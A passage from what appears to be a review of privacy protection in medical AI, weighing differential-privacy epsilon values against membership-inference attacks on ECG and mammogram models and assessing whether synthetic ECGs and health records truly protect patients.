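Many researchers would accept an epsilon of up to 10. *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* describes values below 10 as commonly used in medical imaging, and Mohammadi and colleagues call 5 to 10 "strong" protection. But pure differential privacy at an epsilon of 8 allows an attack that raises an attacker's suspicion from 10% to 99.7%.

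Defenders of large epsilon values can reply that the formula assumes an unrealistically powerful attacker. DP-SGD's guarantee holds even if the attacker sees every noisy training step, but most attackers see only the finished model's predictions. In the larger ECG collection, with 1.8 million patients, Knolle and colleagues detected no effect from including a patient's ECG in training, even at an epsilon of 1,000, when the protection covered whole patients. They compared 200 models, which is a more sensitive test than a normal attack.

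An epsilon that seems safe for one dataset may be unsafe for another. In the smaller collection, which has about 146,000 patients, training at the same epsilon of 1,000 still changed the predictions for 74,070 past recordings.

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, the *Nature* study discussed earlier, also tested private training on ECGs and mammograms. More noise reduced the risk for all patients. At an epsilon of 1 for each recording, a few patients were still more exposed than the limit for a single recording would allow, which can happen when someone contributes several. They conclude that fully preventing membership inference takes stronger protection than people had thought, and that it must protect all of a patient's recordings together. They are optimistic that strong guarantees can come with little loss of accuracy, citing Ziller, Mueller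 and colleagues, in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, among others.

Under pure differential privacy, an attack with a 1% false-positive rate can identify at most e^ε times 1% of members, which is 2.7% at an epsilon of 1. The attack on the SHAREE heart recordings identified 26% of members at a target false-positive rate of 1%. Ruling out an attack that good would require an epsilon below about 3.3 for each patient.

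At 8 or 10, noise can be a useful safeguard if the developer has tested it against strong attacks and checked how well it protects the most exposed patients. But most of the confidence in it comes from those tests, and a better attack could overturn their results. Patients who hear that a model has a "mathematical guarantee" would reasonably expect more. Hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted these tools, according to Physics World (2026), so few patients have even this weaker protection.

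### Synthetic ECGs and health records

Some researchers would rather share artificial data. In *DeepFake electrocardiograms using generative adversarial networks are the beginning of the end*, Thambawita, Isaksen and colleagues (2021) presented this as a way to overcome medicine's privacy problems. They trained a network on 7,233 normal ECGs from two Danish population studies and used it to generate 150,000 new ones. They argued that anyone could use these freely because they were not linked to any individual.

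The method trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into ECGs, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Each improves in response to the other until the generated ECGs look realistic. A commercial ECG program classified 81% of the 150,000 generated ECGs as normal. The average heart rate was 70 beats per minute in both the real and the generated ECGs. Relationships between measurements, such as the one between heart rate and the length of parts of the beat, were also similar.

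These checks show that the ECGs are realistic, but not that they are private. A generator that copied its 7,233 training ECGs would pass every check. Thambawita and colleagues did not train the generator with differential privacy or report any privacy attacks. Their argument that the ECGs belong to the whole population and not to specific patients assumes that the generator did not memorise any patient's ECG. Knolle, Menten and colleagues point out that other researchers have extracted training records from language models and image generators. A matching network like the Imperial team's could test whether the generated ECGs resemble those of the training patients more than those of similar people who were left out.

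In *An integrated evaluation framework for synthetic clinical data in severely imbalanced settings*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested for privacy leaks. They trained two kinds of generator, without differential privacy, on 20 facts about each of 5,831 people in rural Korea. Membership inference did no better than chance, with AUCs from 0.496 to 0.502. They also found that the distance from a real person's record to the nearest synthetic record was similar for people inside and outside the training data.

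This is reassuring about the average person, but not about the most exposed. Kim and colleagues present the 99th percentile of the distances as the risk to the most vulnerable 1%, but a larger distance means less exposure, so that figure describes the safest 1%. The people most at risk would be those with the smallest distances, which the study does not report separately. The membership attack was also fairly indirect, since it used a classifier trained on the artificial data. *Community benchmarking of generative models for privacy-preserving synthetic bulk RNA-seq data generation*, which covers gene activity data, uses a stricter test that judges each generator by the most successful of several attacks.

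Kim and colleagues avoided differential privacy partly because its noise can distort the patterns of rare conditions, but their artificial data also worked poorly for these conditions. Only 48 people in the study had had a stroke. Classifiers trained on the real data or on one generator's output identified none of the stroke cases in the test data. Those trained on the other generator's output identified 20%, but wrongly flagged about 10% of people who had not had a stroke.

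Training the generator with differential privacy would provide the missing guarantee that its artificial patients, however many it produced, could not reveal more about a real one than the chosen epsilon and delta allow. But it can make the results much worse. In one study of health records that Mohammadi and colleagues list, the AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.68 at an epsilon of 10, and to 0.66 at an epsilon of 1. For generated heart scans, a standard measure of their difference from real scans rose from 15.4 to 26.8 at an epsilon of 10.

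A private generator might still suit a research database like UK Biobank, which would otherwise have to divide its privacy budget among thousands of projects. It could use the budget once, to train the generator, and give every project the artificial data. But all the projects would then share the generator's errors, and the noise might remove from the data a rare disease that a researcher wanted to study.
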